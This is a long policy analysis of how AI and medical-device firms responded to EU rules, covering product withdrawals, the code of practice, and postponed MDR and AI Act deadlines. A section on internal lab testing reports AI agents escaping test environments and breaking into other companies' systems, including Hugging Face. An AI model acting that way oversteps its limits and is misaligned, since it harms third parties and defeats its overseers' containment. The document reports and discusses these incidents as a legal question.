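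### Which laws the companies blamed

The table lists the best-known cases since 2024, including one that had nothing to do with European law.

| Date | Product and response | Law named | Later in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google launches AI Overviews, its AI-written search answers, without Europe | GDPR, DMA and AI Act, named by US firms as a group | Yes, in several countries from March 2025 |
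| June 2024 | Apple withholds Apple Intelligence from iPhones and iPads | DMA | Yes, from April 2025 |
| July 2024 | Meta withholds its multimodal Llama models | EU regulation in general; the dispute was over the GDPR | Only inside products from non-EU firms |
| July 2024 | Meta launches its AI assistant elsewhere first | EU regulation in general | Yes, from March 2025, at first for text only |
| July 2025 | Meta refuses to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models | AI Act | Not a product withdrawal |
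| June 2026 | Apple withholds Siri AI from iPhones and iPads | DMA | Not by early November 2026 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic pulls its Claude Fable and Mythos models | US export controls | Yes, from July 2026 |

Before Google launched AI Overviews in Europe, American companies gave three laws, including the AI Act, as reasons for caution, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. Many European policymakers suspected that the companies were slowing their launches to make a political point. Google later brought the feature to Europe while all three laws were still in force, so none of them made it impossible to offer. The launch doesn't settle whether Google had been cautious or was bargaining.

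The last row shows that Europeans can lose access to AI models for reasons other than European law. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier than European law to European access to the strongest models. Both Anthropic models became available again on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare.

### Meta's licence for Europeans

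Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images, audio and video as well as text, but not in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that Meta's problem was with how it could train models on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not with the AI Act. Regulators had made Meta pause that training in June, and a couple of weeks later they sent it dozens of questions. The Decoder's *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now* adds that Meta's AI assistant would also not launch in the EU at first.

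Meta's other decisions support the GDPR explanation. It planned to launch the multimodal model in the UK, where data protection law is nearly identical but the company said it faced less uncertainty. It also kept offering text-only models in the EU. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models cover those too, so a company trying to avoid the Act would have had reason to withhold both kinds. Training on photos and videos of people raises harder questions under the GDPR than training on text, which fits GovAI's finding that models for images, audio and video faced greater barriers.

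Meta and other companies made a similar complaint in an open letter, which said that interventions by data protection authorities had "created huge uncertainty" about which data they can use to train AI. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* quotes an expert who traces the problem to the GDPR, which does not make clear whether companies may collect training data from the web.

Some later reports attributed the exclusion to the AI Act instead. When Llama 4 came out with the same exclusion, the Dutch technology site IO+ wrote that the AI Act's transparency requirements seemed to be the motive. IO+ was inferring this, and the exclusion had begun before those requirements applied, so its report is not enough to count the case as a product lost to the AI Act.

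Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* only partly excludes the EU. It withholds the rights to multimodal models from individuals who live there and companies with their main place of business there, but this restriction doesn't apply to people who use a finished product that contains such a model.

Under the rules in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a firm in Lyon can't use Llama 4 to read the pictures in an app that describes photographs to blind people. The same rules let a Boston firm build the app with Llama 4 and sell it in Lyon. The Boston firm can also employ developers in a Lyon office to work on the model, though they may not use it for their own projects at home. If the Lyon firm had an American subsidiary, the subsidiary could build the app, as long as nobody at the French parent took part.

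So European consumers lose relatively little, but European developers lose a free component that their foreign rivals can use. If the Boston app went on sale in the EU, a count of products missing from that market would show no loss.

Meta resumed training on Europeans' data in 2025, so it could have lifted the exclusion then if the pause had been the only obstacle. Its help page still describes the exclusion for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, although the site now also lists Meta's newer Muse models. Meta may have seen no reason to rewrite the licences of old models, or it may still think their training data carries a legal risk.

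### Apple's phones and Macs

Apple blamed the DMA when it delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024 (DW, *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe*, 2024). The DMA requires designated "gatekeeper" platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. The designation covers Apple's phone and tablet software but not its Mac software, and Fortune (2024) reported in August that the features would come to European Macs after all.

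The GDPR and the AI Act apply to both Macs and iPhones, so if either law had been the obstacle, Apple should have withheld Apple Intelligence from both devices. But by late October, Mac users in the EU could use it in American English, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Rolling Out in the European Union Starting in April 2025* (2024), while iPhone users had to wait.

Apple Intelligence features reached European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after their American launch. A commentator in *Apple Intelligence Available in EU* doubts that regulation delayed them. Until then the features had worked only in varieties of English, and Apple needed time to train its models in other European languages. This could explain why Apple chose April for the full launch, but not why Europeans could use the English version on Macs in October and not on iPhones.

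In June 2026 Apple did the same with Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says Europeans will get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones, iPads or the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. The AI Act is again an unlikely cause, for the same reason as in 2024.

Apple and the Commission disagree about what happened in their talks. Apple says the Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their other apps. Apple designed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, that would let rivals reach the same functions more safely. It proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU straight away and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

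Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stopped Apple from introducing new products. He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

The two accounts may well describe the same proposal. Under Apple's plan, Siri AI would have had full access to the phone from the first day, and its rivals would have got it only later. Apple calls this a gradual launch, but a competition regulator could reasonably call it an exemption. The DMA allowed the product on a condition that Apple was unwilling to meet in the form the Commission wanted.

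Apple had also been campaigning against the law, for example in *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025), so its explanations also serve as arguments for changing it. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), a post on a German technology blog, calls the DMA a pretext. It notes that Siri AI was probably unfinished and that even the test version lacked many languages. By November, Apple was describing its talks with the EU as constructive, which the blog links to a settlement in a separate dispute over alternative app stores. If that link is real, it suggests Apple was acting more to bargain than out of caution. The blog predicts a European launch in spring 2027, but this is a guess, as Apple has given no date.

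The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* says the 2024 features arrived only after months of negotiation. If the blog's guess is right, Siri AI will also arrive after a long negotiation, and both will be delays rather than lost products.

### The bans of February 2025 and December 2026

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer the emotions of people at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A typical example is software that scans employees' faces for signs of boredom.

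A vendor can respond to the ban on emotion recognition at work by deleting the function, changing it or relabelling it. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a vendor could change its product to analyse a transcript of a call instead of the worker's voice. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as fatigue, so a vendor could also relabel a "stress" score as "tiredness" without changing the software. A call centre product might drop its scores for staff and keep those for customers, whom the ban doesn't cover.

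Old product pages and manuals would show which of these options vendors chose. The EU's database of AI systems won't, because it covers high-risk systems, not banned ones.

Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the features of its facial analysis service that purportedly inferred emotional states. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not ban emotion recognition in workplaces or schools, so Microsoft can't have been responding to that ban. A comparison of the market in January 2025 with the market a year later would not show this removal.

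Nearly all the leading nudification sites stayed open when the ban on them began in December 2026. Their users tick a box to confirm consent, which is the closest documented case of a provider responding to an AI Act deadline by relabelling a system without changing it. The ban covers images made without consent, so the box lets a site present itself as a tool for consensual pictures while the software works as before. This defence is weak if nothing in the system checks whether the user's confirmation is true. No court or authority has had time to rule on it.

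### Who signed the code of practice

Duties for providers of new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. In July, the European Commission had published a voluntary code of practice to help them comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that sign the code can comply more simply. They also have more certainty about what the Commission expects, because it promised to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code.

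About 26 companies were on the first list, published the day before the duties began. Euronews named Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among them. TechInformed noted that the list included no Chinese companies.

The list of signatories on the European Commission's website has since shrunk from 28 names, including Anthropic, to 21. Eight names have gone and one, AI Studio Delta, is new. None of the eight, which include Lawise, Cyber Institute and Humane Technology, is a major model developer, and some may not develop general-purpose models at all. All the large companies that signed are still listed.

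xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security and accused the rest of the code of "overreach". It has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta signed nothing and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

Meta refused to sign the code of practice but didn't take a product off the market. This is the clearest case of a large AI company objecting to the AI Act by name. The duties bind providers whether or not they sign, so Meta has to comply in its own way and convince the Commission that it has done so. That leaves it with less certainty than signing would have given it, but free to argue about what the law requires.

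Signing or refusing had little consequence in the first year, because the Commission's enforcement powers over these models only started on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company that expected to fail an evaluation had little reason to leave Europe before August 2026. If the duties themselves drive models out, the evidence is more likely to come from late 2026 onwards than from the months GovAI studied.

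### Did companies hurry to release models before August 2025?

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so providers had a reason to release early. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, both just after the cutoff. If the extra two years had mattered much to them, they could probably have launched a week earlier.

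Two releases are too few to rule out a rush among the others. A better test would compare the number of releases in June and July 2025 with other months, and with the same months in other years. GovAI's collection of release dates could be used to do this for the four companies it covers. Smaller developers would have to be counted separately, since compliance costs are a greater burden for them.

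Frequent model releases are also a reason to expect the effect to be small. A developer that releases a new model every six months might launch one on 1 August 2025 instead of 10 August. That model would escape the duties until August 2027, by which time the developer would probably have retired it. But the next model would arrive in early 2026 and have to comply from its first day. The developer needs the same lawyers, documents and copyright policy either way, so the early launch saves only a few months of preparation. The exemption for high-risk systems is worth more, since an unchanged hiring tool can stay on sale for years.

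### Have providers narrowed what their products are for?

The duties for high-risk uses begin on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, so a provider gains little by changing its documents now. Some terms of use already exclude purposes listed as high-risk in Annex III. Meta's rules for Llama, for example, forbid using the models to operate critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid.

The AI Act is probably not the reason Meta bans the use of Llama to run power grids, though the ban looks like narrowing. The ban applies worldwide, and the example in Meta's help page is an electric company serving the city of Burlington. A company trying to avoid a European classification could have limited the ban to Europe, as Meta did with its multimodal models. The ban also depends on the task rather than the customer, so the operator of a German power grid may still use Llama for work unrelated to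 running the grid.

A provider can respond to a law without mentioning it. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examined how the privacy policies of language model providers had changed. It found the GDPR's vocabulary throughout them, even outside Europe, but "only faint traces" of the AI Act. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act explicitly, in a supplementary document. However, privacy policies are the natural place for a data protection law to have an effect, whereas a provider that wanted to exclude recruitment as a use of its system would do so in the terms of use, the manual and the sales pages.

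Researchers could track those documents from now until 2028 and compare them with their American versions. If a company removes CV ranking from its European sales page but still advertises it on the American one, fashion or branding is unlikely to be the reason.

AI agents may give providers the strongest reason to narrow what they offer. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. More paperwork would not make a hiring agent with that problem compliant, so its provider has to make it more predictable, keep it out of Europe, or stop offering it for hiring.

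### What European firms told researchers

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a commissioned white paper, draws on 15 interviews held in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers chose participants to cover a wide range of views, including large companies such as SAP and BMW, smaller firms and civil society groups. This sample helps identify what kinds of response exist, but it can't show how common they are.

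The participants were broadly positive about the AI Act, and the authors conclude that the Act itself is not the main obstacle. Companies struggled more with the way it overlaps with other EU laws. Their examples were quite specific:

- The bank N26 put the overlap between the AI Act's conformity assessment and existing rules for banks at about 90%.
- SAP expected to report the same incident under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law.
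- BMW found that the AI Act and the GDPR define "biometric data" differently.
- The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, said that a firm may need sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test a system for bias, while the GDPR restricts the use of such data.

In health care, the order of steps was a problem because the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence before a product gets its CE mark, while the AI Act seems to require the mark before the clinical evaluation. Doreen Soeder of the health software firm Tiplu said human oversight was the only really new element in the AI Act, since her industry already had thorough standards for managing risk.

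These overlaps make it harder to tell which law led a company to drop a product. If a company abandons a diagnostic program in 2028, it will have faced the AI Act, the GDPR and a notified body's assessment under the MDR at the same time. Researchers who survey companies about only the AI Act or only the MDR would attribute the whole decision to that law.

Some companies said they deliberately limit or avoid high-risk AI, even when they lose business as a result. Several reported that clients had become more reluctant to adopt AI. Comparing markets would not detect this withholding, because the product is never built or finds no buyer. At the time of the interviews, the duties were still due in August 2026, ten months away, so companies were already making decisions about rules that did not yet apply.

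The researchers also list "positioning to minimize regulatory exposure" and "calculated non-compliance" among the strategies they identified. The first supports the idea that firms adjust how they present a product, but the white paper doesn't document a case in which a firm reworded a product's purpose. A civil society participant worried about this too, describing the Act's exemptions as something that "sounds to us like a loophole to opt out".

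Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment firm Empion said that firms that take the law seriously spend a lot on understanding it, "while others simply ignore it because there are no enforcement authorities yet". For a firm that expects no inspection, carrying on as before is cheaper than leaving the market, complying or rewriting the manual. The model of app developers left out developers who ignore the law, but they may be common in the AI Act's first years.

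The App Association, a trade group whose funders include Apple, surveyed small technology companies in Europe and the United States. Nearly 60% of the European companies and 44% of the American ones said that regulation had delayed their product development, according to *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025).

The American figure matters more than the headline one because almost half of the companies surveyed in the United States also reported delays, although the country had no federal counterpart to the AI Act. If European companies would have reported delays at the same rate without EU technology law, that law accounts for about 16 percentage points of the European figure, and the AI Act for an unknown part of those. The question was about delays in development, so the results don't show how many products never went on sale. The survey's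 sponsor also has an interest in the results, particularly while Apple is in dispute with the Commission.

### Are a lab's internal tests research?

A company can also keep a model off the market and continue to use it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Nobody outside the company could buy or use that model, so it was unclear whether the AI Act applied to it.

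Article 2 of the Act contains two exclusions that a lab could rely on. One exempts AI built solely for scientific research, and the other covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue an exemption for research puts the labs' internal testing outside the law's scope.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, takes the opposite view and warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house. She argues that this issue is becoming more important because companies increasingly use AI to develop more AI, much of it internally.

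Both sides can find support in the text. The word "solely" weakens the case of a lab whose research model also writes code for its commercial products. Under the Act's preamble, a provider's use of its own model doesn't count as placing it on the market if the use is purely internal, is not essential to providing others with a product or service, and does not affect people's rights. A model confined to a sealed test would probably meet those conditions. One that helps build the company's next product may not, and it is hard to describe a break-in at another company as purely internal use.

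The exclusion for testing before launch does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act defines these as temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. An agent that escapes from a simulation is operating in the real world, but nobody planned that as a test. A lab could therefore argue that the exclusion still applies, even if the agent caused real damage.

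By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, because both had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

If the AI Act's exclusions cover internal work, a lab could avoid the Act's duties for its strongest model by not releasing it, even if it used that model to develop weaker ones for sale. The lab would have to meet the duties only for the models it sells. If the exclusions don't cover internal work, the lab would have to meet the duties for the internal model too.

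## What happens when the deadline is moved

EU legislators have postponed both the MDR's deadlines and the AI Act's high-risk duties, which offers a rough test of why firms withdraw products. A later date should keep a product on sale if the firm was running out of time to comply, but it only delays withdrawal if compliance costs more than the product earns.

Suppose a certificate costs €50,000 a year over its life. One catheter earns €80,000 a year before that cost and another earns €30,000, and notified bodies are running 18 months late. Without an extension, both catheters leave the market at the deadline. With two more years, the first gets its certificate and stays, while the second leaves when the extension ends. An outsider can't tell the two apart until then. The test of whether extensions keep products on the market or only delay their withdrawal will therefore not be complete before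 the end of 2027, when the MDR's first final deadline arrives and the AI Act's duties for listed uses begin to apply.

### More time under the MDR, but only for those who applied

The first postponement of the MDR made the later crowding worse. Because of the pandemic, legislators moved the start of the law from May 2020 to May 2021 but left the end of the transition for old certificates at 26 May 2024. Manufacturers therefore had three years between the two dates instead of four.

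The longer extension came in March 2023 with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called Regulation 2023/607. It gave the riskiest devices until the end of 2027 and most others until the end of 2028. Manufacturers could use the extra time only if they met several conditions:

- The device still complied with the old directives and posed no unacceptable risk.
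- Its design and intended purpose did not change significantly.
- By 26 May 2024, the manufacturer had a quality management system that met the MDR and had applied to a notified body.
- By 26 September 2024, the manufacturer and the notified body had signed a written agreement.

The manufacturer could apply to have a replacement device assessed instead of the old one. A firm with an outdated heart monitor could therefore keep selling it while a notified body assessed the replacement.

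Some certificates had already expired when the extension took effect. Legislators revived them only if the manufacturer had signed an agreement with a notified body before the expiry date, or if a national authority had allowed more time. This favoured firms that had acted before they knew an extension was coming.

Legislators also dropped a rule that would have banned the sale of old stock one year after the transition ended. They did not want safe devices still in warehouses to be thrown away.

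Whether a manufacturer could meet the conditions depended partly on the notified bodies. A manufacturer that applied on the last permitted day had four months to get an agreement signed. In a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 22% of manufacturers said this step took more than six months on average. Ten manufacturers also reported a total of 27 refused applications, 21 of them because the notified body lacked the resources. One or two firms could account for most of the 21, but these refusals show that a willing applicant could still have been turned away.

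### Many more agreements, few more certificates

The institute's surveys cover the situation in October 2023 and October 2024, so the two dates that manufacturers had to meet fell between them.

| Manufacturers of medical devices | October 2023 (501 firms) | October 2024 (161 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Had an agreement with a notified body | 67% | 90% |
| Needed an agreement but had none | 20% | 4% |
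| Did not need a notified body | 13% | 6% |
| Had MDR certificates for a tenth or less of the products that needed them | 57% | 50% |
| Had MDR certificates for more than nine tenths | 22% | 22% |

Among the firms that needed a notified body, the share with an agreement rose from about 77% to 95%. The rise is too large to be chance, but the two samples differ. Firms that had given up on the MDR had little reason to answer the second survey. If only the firms that already had agreements in 2023 had replied, the share would have reached 100% even if no firm had signed a new one.

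The seven-point fall in the share of firms with few certificates is much weaker evidence of change, because a gap of up to about nine points could easily arise by chance even between two random samples of these sizes.

The extra time may still have helped. The 2024 deadlines required manufacturers to apply for a certificate and sign an agreement, not to hold the certificate, and 58% of manufacturers said that an assessment covering both their quality system and their product took 19 months or more. A firm that signed in September 2024 was unlikely to get a certificate before the spring of 2026.

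The dates therefore seem to have got manufacturers to start the procedure. Whether they finish it depends on the cost, which an extension doesn't reduce and which was the reason manufacturers gave most often for dropping devices. Some may have applied only to keep an old product on sale until 2028.

The European Commission now takes a similar view. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the MDR, calls the repeated extensions a short-term solution that could not fix the underlying structural problems. By then, legislators had also extended the separate deadlines for diagnostic tests twice.

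### Why legislators postponed the AI Act

The official reasons for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties resemble those for the MDR. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union blames late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which threatened to raise compliance costs significantly. Certifiers were not ready either. The codes they must use to specify which kinds of AI they want to assess became law only with the Omnibus.

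The European Commission had first proposed a movable date. It would have issued a decision once standards, guidelines or similar support were available. The duties would have started six months after that decision for the uses listed in Annex III (December 2027 at the latest) and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products (August 2028 at the latest).

Under the proposal, the duties for hiring tools would have begun on 1 September 2027 if the Commission had confirmed on 1 March that support was ready. Under the final law they begin on 2 December, because legislators fixed the start dates at the latest ones the proposal allowed. This made the dates certain but ruled out an earlier start. The proposal would not have let firms wait indefinitely for standards either, since the duties would have started on the latest dates even if no standard existed.

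Unlike the MDR's extension, the AI Act's has no conditions for providers, who don't have to apply to anyone, register their systems or show that they have begun to prepare. The new deadlines apply to the Commission, which must publish guidelines on how the Act fits with product laws by 1 August 2027, and a template for monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

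The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), expressed concern about the postponement and asked legislators to consider keeping the original timeline for some duties. According to a summary on the Romanian data protection authority's website (dataprotection.ro), they accepted some of the reasons for delay as "at least partially objective".

Their most specific objection was to the exemption for existing systems. *European data protection authorities issue joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus*, on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, explains that a later start permanently exempts more high-risk systems, because providers can bring them to market before the requirements apply. For example, a hiring tool launched in March 2027 would have faced the full duties under the 2024 text but is now exempt.

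This casts doubt on the European Commission's claim that its proposal would not change the Act's impact on fundamental rights. The Commission reasoned that the amendments did not affect which AI systems the Act regulates. They leave the regulated categories unchanged, but they do affect whether the Act covers individual systems launched during the delay. The Commission also carried out no formal impact assessment, saying there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But an assessment could have compared the proposal with postponing the duties without moving the cut-off for the exemption.

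A staff paper examined the proposal's effects, and the Commission estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million. The savings from postponement need to be weighed against the protection people lose when a provider never has to check an exempt system.

The data protection bodies also wanted to keep the original dates for transparency duties. Legislators gave providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video four extra months to start marking their output, instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

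### What firms did with the extra time

There is little public evidence yet that firms paused AI projects because of the August 2026 deadline and resumed them after it was postponed. The Omnibus had been in force for only four months by early December 2026, and companies rarely announce that they have shelved a product. In autumn 2025, some European firms told researchers that they were limiting or avoiding high-risk AI, but it is not known whether the delay changed their minds.

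A rise in launches before December 2027 could come from firms that had been waiting for clearer rules or from firms that want the exemption. Their later behaviour would be more informative. Firms that wanted clarity should go on to comply and keep improving their products, while firms that wanted the exemption should leave their designs alone. Comparing version histories before and after the cut-off could help tell them apart.

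The delay also benefited firms that had put off preparing in the hope of a postponement. A provider that needed six months to prepare for August 2026 had to start by early February, when the postponement was only a proposal. Parliament did not adopt its position until 16 June, less than seven weeks before the original deadline.

Suppose two firms each planned to launch a hiring tool in September 2026, and one spent €400,000 on compliance that spring while the other waited. With the deadline moved, the firm that waited can still launch in the same month and may never have to spend that money on its product. The law firm Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* had noted that the proposal extended the exemption as well as the deadline, so a well-advised firm could have foreseen this possibility.

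The first firm's spending isn't entirely wasted. Some customers may insist on a compliant product, and the firm will already have paid part of the cost of redesigning its tool. The Omnibus also helps firms that prepare early by letting them use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards to detect and correct bias before the high-risk duties begin.

Medical device manufacturers that obtained MDR certificates early may have to renew them while competitors are still selling under old approvals. A certificate lasts at most five years, so one obtained in 2022 has to be renewed in 2027. The 73 certified manufacturers in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey expected about 100 of their certificates to expire in 2026, 225 in 2027 and 300 in 2028. Under the present rules, these renewals will come due just as late manufacturers face their final deadlines.

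### Whether to update an exempt system

If a firm puts a system on the market before the AI Act's cut-off, a later significant redesign brings all the compliance costs the firm has so far avoided, on top of the cost of programming.

Suppose the maker of the applicant ranker is considering updates in January 2029, when the product has four years of sales left. Compliance would cost €400,000. For simplicity, the example leaves out yearly compliance costs and interest.

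| Update | Extra profit over four years | Cost of the update | Net gain if the exemption survives | Net gain if the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better language model, no pressure from rivals | €400,000 | €50,000 | €350,000 | −€50,000 |
| The same model, while rivals are taking customers | €640,000 | €50,000 | €590,000 | €190,000 |
| Correction of a bias against older applicants | €40,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 | −€380,000 |

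In the first case, the better model would raise profit from €150,000 a year to €250,000. The firm would make the update if it had already complied, but not if updating ended its exemption. In the second case, the old version would lose customers each year and earn €360,000 over the four years, compared with €1 million for the new version, so the firm would update and comply. Competition can therefore end the freeze, and may do so quickly in fast-moving markets.

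The third case is the most worrying. Correcting the bias would bring in few new customers, so the firm would do it only if the change were small enough to keep the exemption. Adjusting one setting might qualify, but retraining the whole model might not. The Commission has said it is preparing guidelines on "substantial modification", the term that the Act's preamble links to significant changes. Until it publishes them, a cautious lawyer could advise against a fix that would make the product fairer. An employer that uses a biased ranker can still break discrimination law, so the supplier still has some reason to correct the bias.

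A provider may not be able to freeze its system. If the ranker runs on another company's language model and that company retires the model, the provider has to switch to a different one. Whether the switch counts as a significant change could depend on how much the ranker's behaviour changes.

The MDR creates the same incentive, but only until the extension ends, and manufacturers could apply for a replacement device in the meantime.

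Manufacturers want to change their products. In the survey with data to October 2024, 788 of the 2,137 applications under the MDR (37%) were for changes to existing certificates. Some of these were probably administrative, such as adding a product to a certificate. But a manufacturer with a legacy device has to put off any significant change until it has a new certificate.

Medical software in a low risk class is the closest precedent for rushing a product to market. Under the extension, a developer that had declared its app compliant by 25 May 2021 can sell it without a notified body's certificate until the end of 2028, if the app moved up a class and the developer met the later conditions. A developer that finished an identical app a day later needed the certificate before its first sale.

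Developers did not know in 2021 that the period would be so long, because the transition was then due to end in 2024. Even a three-year transition would have been a good reason to hurry. It is unclear how many did, because the survey counts devices that moved up a class but does not separate software from other products, such as reusable surgical instruments.

If there was a rush, declarations for Class I software would cluster in the months before 26 May 2021. The European device register became compulsory too late to include apps that had already disappeared. Researchers could still collect the surviving apps' dated declarations and compare these apps' later updates with those of certified apps.

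### Colorado moved the date without an exemption

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, covers AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The original version required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Deployers also had to assess the system's impact and tell people when using it for such a decision.

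These duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on changes to the duties and passed a bill that only moved the start to 30 June 2026. The delay gave them the 2026 session to renegotiate the law, so both the new date and the duties could still change.

Colorado's delay, unlike the EU's, arose mainly from a dispute over what the law should demand and of whom, which technical standards could not resolve. The law did not require a certifier's approval, and firms could defend themselves partly by showing that they followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk. One such framework, from the US standards agency NIST, had existed since 2023.

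Colorado's 2024 law also had no equivalent of the AI Act's exemption for existing systems. An employer that kept using a ranker after the start date would have had duties under the law no matter when it had bought the program. Postponing such a law gives firms more time, but no reason to rush out a product and then freeze it. If developers hurried to launch in Europe but not in Colorado, the exemption would be a more likely cause than the date, though differences between the two markets would make the comparison rough.

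### Fixed dates or dates tied to standards

A deadline tied to standards protects firms from having to comply before anyone has explained how. It also avoids punishing manufacturers for their certifiers' lack of staff. The applications refused under the MDR show that this kind of punishment can happen to firms that try to comply.

A movable date is hard to plan for. Under the Commission's proposal, a provider of a hiring tool could have had only six months' notice of the exact start date, and many firms need longer to build a risk management system and test their data. Industry experts also help write the standards, so firms that want a delay could gain from slow progress on them.

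Fixed dates have a different weakness, because they work only if firms believe in them. Suppose a provider can prepare now for €400,000 or wait and do the same work in a rush for €500,000. If it waits and legislators postpone the duties again, it can launch under the exemption and pay nothing. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of another postponement is above 20%. After the delays to the MDR and the AI Act, a provider could reasonably think the chance is that high.

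The final Omnibus is meant to solve this by fixing the dates and instructing the Commission to have the support ready in time. That may not be enough. The 2024 Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, in May. If the standards are late again in 2027, firms can make the same case for more time.

The MDR's conditional extension is probably the better model when a date has to move. Manufacturers got more time because notified bodies were overloaded, but they first had to apply for certification. Legislators could not copy this exactly in the AI Act, because most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products and have no certifier to apply to. They could instead have asked providers to register their existing systems by a set date, with a description of the intended purpose, in return for the exemption.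 Registration would cost far less than full compliance and would give authorities a list of the exempt systems.
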